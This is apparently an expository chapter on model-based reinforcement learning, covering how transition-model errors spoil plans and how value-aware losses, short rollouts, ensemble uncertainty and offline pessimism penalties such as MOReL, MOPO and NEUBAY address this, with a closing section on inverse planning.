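*Modeling What Changes* (2026) describes a planner that has to push one of three objects to a goal. The planner succeeded every time with the real simulator but never with either of two learned models, even though random actions succeeded 15% of the time. One model predicted that objects would move 5 to 10 centimetres without being touched. After the other model was retrained on more varied data, the planner succeeded 23% of the time with it, which was not significantly better than random actions.

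Jia and colleagues found that every failure on short tasks from Metaworld, a collection of robot-arm tasks, was a scoring failure. In their tests with DINO-WM, the cost computed from real outcomes correctly ranked a successful and a failed plan for the same task 98% of the time, but the cost computed from predictions did so only 25% of the time. When they made DINO-WM less accurate on Push-T by storing its predictor's numbers with only 4 bits each, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% to 91%, with the task and planner unchanged.

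These failures involve prediction errors, but not necessarily errors that compound. The faulty pushing models had trouble with states unlike their training data, and the Metaworld plans covered only six planning steps. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* gives more direct evidence of information loss along a rollout. The score of a classifier that detected obstacles from a driving model's encodings fell steadily from 0.85 to 0.71 over 15 predicted steps, where 0.5 is chance. This result comes from a single training run.

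TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel plan over short horizons, which limits how far errors can compound, so their results provide little evidence about long rollouts. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* tested longer ones. Extending the rollout from 5 steps to 30, far enough to reach the goal, raised the success rate with replanning from 30% to 47%. This took six times the computation, but longer rollouts also helped when the computing budget was equal. For that model, the errors that accumulated over 30 steps did less harm than stopping well short of the goal. Five-step rollouts succeeded more often still, at 76%, when an expert demonstration supplied subgoals five steps apart.

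## Training the model for the decisions it will serve

If errors in the transition model spoil the plans, an engineer can change the training loss to measure errors in what the planner will use. One option is to measure the gaps between the next-state values expected under the learned and true models, since the simulation lemma shows that a policy's value error depends only on these gaps. Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski introduced in 2017, trains the model to reduce them directly.

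### Penalising errors in value

For a state s and action a, the value-aware loss is

max over V in 𝒱 of (average of V(s′) in the real system − average of V(s′) in the model)²

and training reduces its average over the recorded states and actions. The maximum is there because nobody knows the true value function in advance. The engineer specifies a set 𝒱 of candidates, and the loss uses the one that makes the model look worst. In the ball-catching example, a model could leave out the moving leaves at no cost if no candidate depends on them, but misplacing the ball would raise the loss.

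The choice of 𝒱 affects how much of the state the model has to get right. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that if the candidates in 𝒱 are Lipschitz functions, the loss amounts to a Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real next states. With a set that broad, the model again has to predict every part of the state correctly.

Finding the worst candidate is also a hard optimisation problem. In 2018 Farahmand proposed an iterative version that uses the program's latest value estimate, V̂, in place of the worst candidate. The program fits the model so that the average of V̂ over predicted next states matches its average over recorded ones. It then uses the model to compute a better V̂ and fits the model again.

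### When two models are interchangeable

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define when a planner can treat two models as the same. Many planners repeatedly apply a Bellman update, which replaces a state's value v(s) with the average of r + γv(s′) under some policy. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will get the same results from either model.

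Adding policies or functions to the sets rules out more models, and if the sets include every policy and function, only the true model is left. Smaller sets can leave much of the model undetermined. One of the team's test worlds has 68 states and four actions, so its transition probabilities contain 18,224 free numbers. By the team's formula, requiring correct updates for every policy but only ten value functions could leave as many as 15,776 of those numbers undetermined. A model that is correct for several functions is also correct for any weighted sum of them, so if an agent computes values as weighted sums of fixed features, the model only needs to give correct updates for those features.

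Grimm and colleagues give an example in which a model with a worse likelihood leads to a better plan. A system has three states, and every move into state 1 earns a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so the best policy stays in state 1 as often as possible. The model is too simple to be exact. For each action taken in state 1, it has one adjustable number, the probability of moving to state 2, and it splits the rest equally between states 1 and 3. The value-based fit uses a single function, which is 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere:

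| Action in state 1 | Stays in 1 | Moves to 2 | Moves to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, real system | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| a, fitted by likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| a, fitted by value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b, real system and both models | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood gets the probability of state 2 exactly right, but this makes action a look less likely than action b to stay in state 1. A planner using this model chooses b and earns 0.625 per step on average, whereas a would earn 0.714. The value-based fit brings the chance of staying as close to 0.6 as the model allows, so the planner correctly chooses a. However, this fit assigns zero probability to a move that happens 40% of the time, so its expected negative log-likelihood for action a is infinite, compared with 1.09 for the maximum likelihood fit.

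Grimm and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on a four-room maze, a game of catching a falling ball, and a cart-pole balancing task, while limiting the models' capacity. Planning generally worked better with the value-based models, and their advantage was largest when capacity was most restricted.

### Predicting rewards and values along real actions

MuZero, a game-playing system that Schrittwieser and colleagues published in 2020, made this kind of training well known. It encodes the current observation as a vector and then applies a sequence of recorded actions in a latent transition model. After each action it predicts the reward, the value, and the move probabilities that its tree search would produce. It never has to predict the next observation. With one real reward in the target, the value part of the loss after m model steps is

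(V̂(ẑₘ) − [rₘ + γV̂(sₘ₊₁)])²

where ẑₘ is the predicted vector, rₘ is the recorded reward for the next action, and sₘ₊₁ is the recorded state that followed. Targets can also include more real rewards before the value estimate. According to Rawat, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, as AlphaZero had been.

Those games are deterministic. Jiang shows that in a random system, this kind of loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the true one, however much data there is. The example uses only the reward predictions. An episode has two steps. Whatever the first action, the system moves to state A or state C with equal probability. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. In a third state, B, either action earns 1/2, but the system never goes there. The recorded actions were random.

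To compute the loss, the program replays the recorded actions in the model and compares the predicted rewards with the recorded ones. The true model samples A or C at random, regardless of which one occurred in the recording. Half the time, its predicted reward is off by 1, so its average squared error is 1/2. A wrong model that always moves to B predicts a reward of 1/2, which is off by 1/2 every time, so its average squared error is only 1/4.

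The wrong model is unreliable for choosing policies that react to the state. An agent that goes left in A and right in C earns 1 every time, but the wrong model predicts that it will earn 1/2. Replaying a fixed sequence of actions can't reveal this error, because the loss doesn't cover actions that depend on whether the agent is in A or C.

In deterministic systems the loss eventually identifies the right values, but Jiang shows that it may need an enormous amount of data. In Jiang's example, only the last of H actions affects the reward, with left earning 1 and right earning 0. The wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 if the agent goes right at every step. If the recorded actions are random, an episode reveals this mistake with probability 1/2ᴴ, or about one in a million for 20 steps. The wrong model's state is also a record of all past actions, while the real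 state does not change with the actions. A loss on next states would therefore expose the wrong model the first time the recorded agent went right.

### Why the true model can lose

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, explain why such losses fail. They call a loss calibrated if minimising it also minimises the error that it stands in for, which here is the squared difference between the average next-state values. Suppose the program samples one next state from the model and compares its value with that of one recorded next state. The average squared difference is

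(difference between the two averages)² + variance in the model + variance in the real system

The last term is the same for every model, but training can reduce the middle one by making the model less random than the real system. Jiang's example fits this formula, with rewards in place of values. Both models predict the correct average reward for either action. The real rewards have a variance of 1/4, which adds 1/4 to each model's loss. The true model's own randomness adds another 1/4 to its loss, while the model that always predicts B has no randomness, so its loss stays at 1/4.

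By this analysis, the problem arises when the model is random, whether or not the real system is. The iterative value-aware loss is calibrated for deterministic models even in random systems. Jiang's wrong model is deterministic, but the two results do not conflict, because calibration here concerns one given value function. Under the policy that goes left in A and right in C, A and C are worth 1 and B is worth 1/2. A loss that used these values would be 0 for the true model and 1/4 for the wrong one.

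Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic latent model can be enough to predict one-step values in a random system. If the next state is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, the model can predict a state worth 50. Such a state always exists under the theorem's assumptions, which include a continuous value function and a state space without gaps. The proof does not show that training will find that state.

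For stochastic models, the correction is to draw at least two next states from the model, estimate the variance of their values, and subtract that variance from the loss. This calibrated loss needs no extra data from the real system.

The correction is not enough for the MuZero-style loss, because that loss usually trains the value function as well as the model. Suppose a state is equally likely to lead to a good state worth 100 or a bad one worth 0, and the model predicts this perfectly. Half the time, the model samples one state when the recording contains the other. The loss then pushes the good state's value towards 0, or the bad state's towards 100. Both end up at 50, so the agent can't tell which one it should try to reach. Subtracting the variance makes the average value right but doesn't guarantee that each state's value is right. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using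 the calibrated loss only for the model and training the value function with a separate loss, which compares a single state's value with the reward and next-state value that followed.

The first test of this used 1,000 small random systems and models too simple to represent them exactly. The policy was fixed and the rewards were known, so the test measured only how accurately each method predicted values. Models trained with the calibrated loss had the lowest error except when the systems were nearly deterministic, and they also had lower error than models fitted by likelihood. The uncalibrated MuZero-style loss did badly even in nearly deterministic systems, because the models started out highly random.

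The second test used seven simulated tasks in which a humanoid or a dog has to move. Calibrating the MuZero-style loss clearly improved results for the humanoid but made less difference for the dog. Random models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic. The best results for the humanoid came from deterministic models trained with the simpler iterative loss, which has no variance to correct. Calibration therefore corrects a problem with random models but doesn't give a reason to choose them over deterministic ones.

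### One objective for the model and the policy

A more ambitious idea is to train the model and the policy on a single objective. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, derived one that is never higher than the logarithm of the policy's true expected return. Raising it, by changing either the model or the policy, therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for that return. The policy acts in the learned model, and each step earns, apart from a constant,

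(1 − γ) log r + log(p/q)

where r is the reward, which must be positive, p is the real probability of the transition, and q is the model's probability. The second term penalises transitions that the model makes more likely than they really are. Nobody knows p, so the program trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from the model's and computes the ratio from its output.

The model that maximises this objective is optimistic by design, because it makes each trajectory's probability proportional to its real probability times its return. If a policy gets a return of 1 or 3 with equal probability, the model gives these outcomes probabilities of 25% and 75%. This alone would raise the predicted average from 2 to 2.5, but the penalty offsets the increase. In a grid world where random noise was equally likely to move the agent in any direction, the learned model's noise pushed it towards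 the goal. An agent trained with this model learned the task faster than one trained with the true dynamics.

In the robot simulations, however, the penalty discouraged the policy from exploring, so the team removed it from the policy's objective. As a result, the guarantee no longer applied, and the model and the policy were again trained on different objectives. On three locomotion tasks, this simplified version did about as well as MBPO, a standard method that trains its models by likelihood. It beat MBPO on all four tasks in which a robot hand manipulates objects. These results support the new way of training the model, but they don't test the joint objective.

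Wei and colleagues' survey sorts methods into four groups and places this one among those that treat control as probabilistic inference. Value equivalence is another group. A third corrects for differences between the training data and the states that matter now, often by giving more weight to transitions like those the current policy produces. Lambert and colleagues also weight transitions, by distance from an expert trajectory, but their weights stay fixed. The last group, differentiable planning, makes the planner part of the network. Training calculates how a change in the model would alter the planner's output, then adjusts the model to improve the real return or the value estimate. This addresses objective mismatch most directly, but the derivatives are more complicated to compute and often approximate.

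### Depending on a value function that is still wrong

A value-aware loss is less useful when its value estimates are inaccurate. Early in training these estimates are mostly wrong, and in a task with rare rewards they may be zero everywhere. Every model then has a loss of zero, so the loss provides no training signal until the agent finds a reward.

A partly trained value function causes a different problem, because the model can reduce its loss by predicting a state that never occurs if the value network happens to give that state the right value. Wei and colleagues report that the loss can also become extremely large when early value estimates are inaccurate. VaGraM, a 2022 method from Voelcker and colleagues, avoids this by returning to squared error on the next state, which keeps predictions close to the recorded states. It gives more weight to errors in the state variables that most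 affect the estimated value.

Many recent systems instead add an ordinary prediction loss. TD-MPC2 trains its latent model to predict the encoding of the next observation as well as rewards and values. Voelcker and colleagues also added such a loss in their humanoid and dog tests. Without it, the iterative value-aware method was stable but made almost no progress on the humanoid tasks.

The two losses can lead to different predictions in a random system. A deterministic model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible next encodings, while one that minimises the value-aware loss predicts an encoding whose value equals the average of their values. The average encoding has this value when the value is a linear function of the encoding plus a constant, but generally not otherwise.

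### Using the model for another task

A model trained for one task's values may be wrong about everything another task needs. In the three-state example, suppose the reward is now for reaching state 2. Action a actually gets there 40% of the time and action b 20%. The likelihood-trained model predicts both probabilities correctly, but the value-trained model predicts that action a never reaches state 2, so a planner using it chooses b and succeeds half as often as it could.

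Training on many tasks should reduce this problem, since each new value function rules out more wrong models. TD-MPC2 provides some evidence for this. Rawat reports that when a single agent was trained on 80 tasks, its normalised score rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. According to Wei and colleagues, this training almost doubled performance after fine-tuning on new tasks. But much of this transfer may be due to TD-MPC2's loss on next encodings, and its developers did not examine the accuracy of the learned model.

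Debugging is also harder, because an engineer can't tell from an impossible prediction alone whether it is a fault or a harmless simplification. Correcting only that prediction might even make the values worse.

### Comparisons with plain prediction losses

The advantage of value-aware losses is clearest when the model is too small for the system or the state contains many irrelevant variables. On two simulated robots, VaGradM performed about as well as likelihood training when the network was large, and better when the network had fewer layers or the researchers added distracting variables.

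Even this advantage does not always appear. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes a related method that trains the model to give the right direction for improving the policy. On a linear control problem, it learned more slowly than likelihood training and ended up worse, but did much better once the researchers added irrelevant variables. On simulated robots, it was no better than likelihood training, with or without those variables. Another method in the survey, which kept the likelihood loss but reweighted the data to suit the current policy, beat VaGradM in all but one of the environments tested. Eysenbach and colleagues found that the original value-aware loss performed poorly in their only test of it, a task in which a robot hand turns a screw.

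The experiment on 1,000 random systems is the best-controlled recent comparison, but it measured value error under a fixed policy, which is an easier test than planning. The humanoid and dog experiments compared value-aware losses only with each other. TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its observations, across 104 control tasks at similar model sizes. But TD-MPC2 chooses actions by searching at every step, while DreamerV3 uses a trained policy, so the result doesn't show how much of the performance gap came from the loss.

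## Limiting how far a plan relies on the model

A learned model will still have errors whatever loss it is trained on, so many systems also limit how much a plan or policy depends on the model's predictions. They keep rollouts short, stop them where the model seems unreliable, or penalise plans that enter those regions.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains a policy on rollouts of only a few steps, each starting from a state that the real system has visited. These starting states come from every stage of the task, so short rollouts can cover a task of 1,000 steps. MBPO generates 400 rollouts for each real step, which provides enough data for 20 to 40 policy updates. A learned value function estimates the rewards that come after a rollout ends.

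The team derived a bound that depends on the rollout length k. Let ε_m be the probability that the model misplaces per step in the states the current policy visits. Let ε_π be the total variation distance between the current policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. If no reward exceeds r_max, the true return falls short of the return from these rollouts by at most

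2r_max/(1 − γ) × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m]

The first term comes from relying on states that the old policy reached, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer. The second comes from model error and grows with rollout length. Lengthening rollouts from k steps to k + 1 improves the bound as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if ε_m is 90% of ε_π, and 69 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π. If ε_m is larger than ε_π, the best length is zero.

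Before running the new policy, an engineer can measure the model's error only in states the old policy visits. A more cautious version of the bound allows for this by adding 2ε_π to the error at every step. The second term then always grows faster than the first shrinks, so the bound is tightest when the model is not used at all. Janner and colleagues checked whether this was too pessimistic by testing models on policies increasingly different from the one that had collected the data. The error grew, but more slowly for models trained on more data, which justifies some use of the model. The bound is still far too loose to guarantee a return. With rewards up to 1, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.05, it limits the shortfall only to about 1,700 at the best length, although no return can exceed 100.

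In practice the team chose rollout lengths by experiment. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the length rose from 1 step to 15 during training, while on other tasks it stayed at 1 or rose to 25. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit on Hopper, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from effectively. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free method it builds on, did after 3 million. The models' predicted returns tended to be lower than the real ones, so there was little sign of model exploitation.

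The Dreamer agents combine short rollouts and a value function in a latent space. Imagined rollouts start from encodings of recorded observations, and the value function supplies the estimated return from the last predicted state. In its simplest form, the estimate for an H-step rollout is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H₋₁ + γᴴV̂(ẑ_H)

If rewards are steady and γ = 0.99, a 15-step rollout supplies only 14% of the estimated return, and the value function supplies the other 86%. Prediction errors can compound over only 15 steps, but errors in the value function greatly affect the estimate.

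MBPO and Dreamer are good evidence that a model trained mainly to predict can support strong control. MBPO fits its models by maximum likelihood alone. Dreamer 4 improved its Minecraft policy using only play simulated by its model.

### Noise in the system and ignorance in the model

A planner with a fixed rollout length relies on the model equally everywhere. To rely on it more where it is accurate, the planner needs an estimate of the model's error. The model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. One is noise in the system, which causes aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if gusts of wind push the cart at random, its next position is uncertain however much data the engineer collects. The other is a lack of data, which causes epistemic uncertainty that more data would remove, as when nobody has recorded a push as strong as the one being planned.

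A network that outputs a Gaussian can learn how noisy the transitions are. But Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that the spread it predicts can take any value on unfamiliar inputs, so a narrow prediction there is not evidence of accuracy.

PILCO, which Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) describe in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, uses a Gaussian process instead of a network. This model averages over the functions that could plausibly have produced the recorded transitions. These functions agree near the data and differ more farther away, so the predicted uncertainty grows where data are scarce.

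PILCO carries this uncertainty through the rollout. It represents the state at each step as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The model turns this into a distribution over the change in state, which PILCO approximates by another Gaussian, with mean μ_Δ and covariance Σ_Δ. The next state then has

mean μ + μ_Δ and covariance Σ + Σ_Δ + C + Cᵀ

where C is the covariance between the state and the change. If the policy pushes the cart back towards the middle of the track, C is negative and the uncertainty can shrink. PILCO then calculates the expected cost of the whole rollout and how it would change with each of the policy's parameters. It learned to control a real cart-pole from 17.5 seconds of experience.

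Gaussian processes scale poorly to many state variables and often fit abrupt contacts badly. PETS, the method of Chua and colleagues, therefore uses an ensemble of five neural networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of the recorded transitions, drawn with replacement, and predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The spread of each Gaussian represents noise in the transitions, while disagreement between the networks represents uncertainty due to limited data. To evaluate an action sequence, PETS simulates many copies of the current state, called particles, and samples each particle's next state from the prediction of one of the networks. PETS replans at every step. On the half-cheetah task, it needed an eighth as much data as SAC.

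A particle can keep the same network throughout a rollout or switch at random at each step. Suppose half the networks predict that a push moves the cart 0.9 metres and half predict 1.1. After 100 pushes, the particles' positions have a standard deviation of 10 metres if each keeps its network, but only 1 metre if they switch, because the errors then mostly cancel. Keeping the network better represents uncertainty about how the cart responds to a push, because the real response doesn't change from step to step. MBPO switches networks at every step, and PILCO treats model uncertainty as independent noise at each step, so both can understate how wrong a long rollout might be.

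PETS also doesn't penalise uncertainty. It picks the action sequence with the highest average return over the particles. If four networks predict a return of 10 for a plan and the fifth wrongly predicts 100, the average is 28. The planner would prefer this plan to one that all five correctly value at 20.

### Penalties for fixed datasets

Such a mistake is more serious in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything on the real system. Two methods from 2020 make the model pessimistic where it might be wrong.

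Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, train four networks and measure their disagreement as the largest distance between any two predictions:

d(s, a) = max over i and j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

If the networks predict that the cart will be at 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.20 metres, their disagreement is 0.21 metres, the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. When the disagreement exceeds a chosen threshold, the rollout moves to an extra state called HALT and stays there, receiving a large negative reward at every step. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the stopping rule but gives zero reward afterwards, which penalises the policy only if it could otherwise have earned positive reward.

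Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the rollout continue but lower its rewards:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy can therefore cross a short uncertain stretch if the rewards beyond it are high enough.

The guarantee for MOPO follows from the simulation lemma, in the version that averages over the states a policy visits in the model. Suppose that λu(s, a) is always at least as large as the discounted gap in next-state value. Then no policy's penalised return exceeds its true return. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, π any other policy, and U(π) the total discounted error estimate along π's rollouts. Then

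true return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π̂ ≥ penalised return of π ≥ true return of π − 2λU(π)

If some policy is worth 80 and its total penalty is 5, MOPO's policy is worth at least 70. In Ross and Bagnell's bound for data collected in advance, the loss also depended on how well the data covered the policy the planner chose. MOPO's penalty removes that dependence without any new data.

MOReL has a similar guarantee. With enough data, its policy's expected return falls short of the best policy's by at most 2R_max/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max and T is the step at which the best policy first enters an unknown region. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 27 if the best policy first enters an unknown region at step 200, and 181 if it does so at step 10. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no method using only the dataset can do much better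 in the worst case.

Neither guarantee covers the methods as programmed, because the model's true error is unknown. In place of that error, MOPO's working version uses the largest standard deviation that any of its networks predicts. This measures randomness in the environment more directly than error in the model, and Yu and colleagues say that it has no theoretical guarantee. They also tune λ, the weight on the penalty, instead of using the value from the theory. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that value could require a penalty of 0.99 wherever the model misplaces 1% of the probability, which would cancel nearly all of even the largest reward.

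Both teams tested their methods on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded control data. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert. Medium data come from a partly trained policy, and medium-expert data add recordings of a better one:

| Data | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 4.9 | 28.0 | 95.4 |
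| Hopper, medium-expert | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 |

MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets. MOReL had a higher average than MOPO, but the two methods also train their policies differently, so this doesn't show that stopping a rollout is better than subtracting a penalty. When Kidambi and colleagues removed MOReL's safeguard in a separate test, the policy at first did about as well as those from earlier offline methods, but on three of four robots it often got worse after a few hundred updates.

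A policy trained with penalties can still outperform the data it learned from. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. Under the new reward, the best recorded episode scored 1,809 and MOPO's policy scored 4,017.

### A failure that remains with a perfect model

If penalties work by correcting for model error, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. They used MOBILE, then a leading penalty method, and kept everything else the same. The penalty is zero when the model is perfect, so the results apply to any method of this type:

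| Data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

The short rollouts cause this problem. Suppose the recorded carts are all between 0 and 10 metres along a track, a cart moves at most 1 metre per step, and rollouts last five steps. A rollout can get past 14 metres only on its last step. The program uses the value of a state at 14.5 metres to update the state before it, but never takes an action from 14.5 metres, so it never corrects that value. If the value network estimates that value at 1,000, the state before it gets a value of about 990, and the error spreads back along the track. The policy then learns to head for 14.5 metres. Sims and colleagues call such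 states edge-of-reach.

They confirmed this in a simple two-dimensional world with known dynamics. Training with 10-step rollouts failed, and the policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards. Supplying the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states used in training, fixed the problem completely.

Exploiting model errors could not have caused the same explosion of values on D4RL, because that would have required predicted rewards of around 100 million per step, and they stayed below 10. Sims and colleagues argue that penalties had worked largely by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also lie.

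Their remedy, RAVL, drops the penalty on the model and instead uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value functions, which is low at edge-of-reach states. RAVL worked with both the learned model and the true dynamics. Chang and colleagues later used the same minimum for planners that search.

Model error can still cause failures elsewhere. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that the learned models for these robots are very accurate, and they recommend combining RAVL with a penalty where models are less accurate. The half-cheetah results also show that short rollouts don't always cause a collapse.

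### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement between networks reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose each network's prediction is the true next state plus a shared error b and an individual error eᵢ. The differences between predictions depend only on the eᵢ, so the networks can agree perfectly no matter how large b is.

Networks in an ensemble usually have the same design, loss and source of data, so they can make the same errors. If the recordings omit a worn bearing, every network will miss its effect. If a motor reaches its limit just above the strongest recorded push, they may all predict that a push twice as strong has twice the effect. Faulty recordings, such as DINO-WM's position data on the Wall task, would mislead any network trained on them. Penalising disagreement on that task helped less than the round-trip check did. The three LeWorldModel checkpoints that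 Lu and colleagues combined also shared most of their errors.

Disagreement can still be a useful warning of model error near the training data. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) compared disagreement with actual error in half-cheetah rollouts and found a rank correlation of 0.80. But the training and test data came from the same dataset, so the result provides little evidence about plans that leave the region it covers.

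### What pessimism costs

Even when a warning about the model's uncertainty is accurate, heeding it can make an agent miss the best action, which may be one that nobody recorded. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a two-armed slot machine. The recorded player pulled only the first arm, which pays out half the time. The networks disagree about ten times as much on the second arm, so a large enough penalty makes an agent pull the first arm forever. If the second arm really pays out 90% of the time, the agent loses about 40 payouts in 100 pulls. An agent that tries the second arm a few times and then commits to the better one would discover this, and would lose only a little on the trials if the second arm were worse.

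Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to robots. It trains 100 networks and treats each as a possible version of the real system. Each rollout uses a single network throughout, and the policy takes the history so far as input, so it can learn to adapt to whichever system it is in. NEUBAY does not penalize disagreement among the networks. A rollout stops early only when the disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the dataset, and the value function then estimates the remaining return. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) had already adapted MBPO's rollouts to where the model seemed reliable, but NEUBAY sets no other limit on rollout length before the episode ends.

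In most of its 1,000-step tasks, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps.

Long rollouts reduce the edge-of-reach problem that short ones caused, because they put less weight on the value estimate at the end of the rollout. At γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 after 5 steps but 0.13 after 200, so overestimated values do much less damage. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data instead of the maximum, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values were far too high.

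The predictions also have to stay usable for that long. NEUBAY rescales the network's internal features at every step, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. Without this rescaling, predicted states on the half-cheetah diverged after about 10 steps. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to 5 lowered the score to 65.9.

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY shows what pessimism costs when everything else stays the same:

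| Penalty strength | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

(NeoRL uses the same three robots, but its recordings cover a narrower range of behaviour.)

The penalties' effects varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On Hopper's medium data, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, every penalty tested made the average much worse.

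NEUBAY shows that a method can do without penalties and short rollouts, but it doesn't show that pessimism is generally a mistake. It had the best average score yet on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. The best pessimistic methods still had higher averages on all four groups of tasks:

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|
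| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY did best on poor or moderately varied data, and worst on data from a narrow range of fairly good behaviour. This fits the slot machine example, since an agent has less to gain from untried actions when the recorded ones are already good. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety matters, because an agent that adapts by trying actions will sometimes try a harmful one.

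Choosing how pessimistic to be is a problem in offline learning. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the real environment, and they report that the methods they compared against were tuned the same way. An engineer who has only a fixed dataset can't tune them this way.

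## How a wrong transition model distorts inferred goals

In inverse planning, an observer works out what an agent would do for each goal it might have, then checks which of these plans best matches what the agent really did. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, state this as an application of Bayes' rule. For a sequence of actions, the rule becomes

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(action 1 | goal) × P(action 2 | goal) × …

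P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing anything. Each other factor is the probability that an agent with this goal would take the observed action in the state it was in. The observer computes the right-hand side for every goal and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The transition model enters through the action probabilities. Agents don't always take the best action, so Chandra and colleagues assume that

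P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

where Q is the return the agent can expect if it takes this action and then pursues the goal, and β determines how reliably the agent prefers better actions. The observer computes Q by planning in the transition model, so every error in a plan's predicted value carries over to the inference. If an error changes the difference in Q between two actions by d, it multiplies the odds between them by exp(βd). At β = 2, the value Chandra and colleagues use, an error of 1 changes the odds about sevenfold. Three such steps change them about four-hundredfold.

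### A closed door

Suppose an agent takes three steps along a corridor that goes around a closed door. It may be heading for room A, just behind the door, or for room B, and the observer considers both equally likely. If the observer knows that the door is closed, the detour makes sense for someone going to A. Each step has a probability of 0.8 under goal A and 0.3 under goal B, so the probability of A is

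0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.3³) = 0.512/0.539 ≈ 0.95

Now suppose the observer's model has the door open. Someone going to A should walk straight through, so each step of the detour has a probability of only 0.2 under goal A. The route to B doesn't use the door, so its probabilities stay at 0.3:

0.2³/(0.2³ + 0.3³) = 0.008/0.035 ≈ 0.23

The observer now concludes that the agent is probably going to B. A longer detour would make the observer more confident in this mistake. After ten such steps, the wrong model gives A a probability of 0.02, while the right one gives it more than 0.999.

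The fault would barely affect the model's average prediction error. If the model covers 1,000 combinations of state and action and only the step through the door is wrong, it predicts 99.9% of them correctly. It makes no errors on the agent's own path, because the agent never tried the door. But the inference also depends on what the model predicts for actions the agent did not take. When the observer plans a route to A, the planner chooses the door because the model is wrong about it, just as a robot's planner can exploit errors in its model.

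### Small errors in learned models

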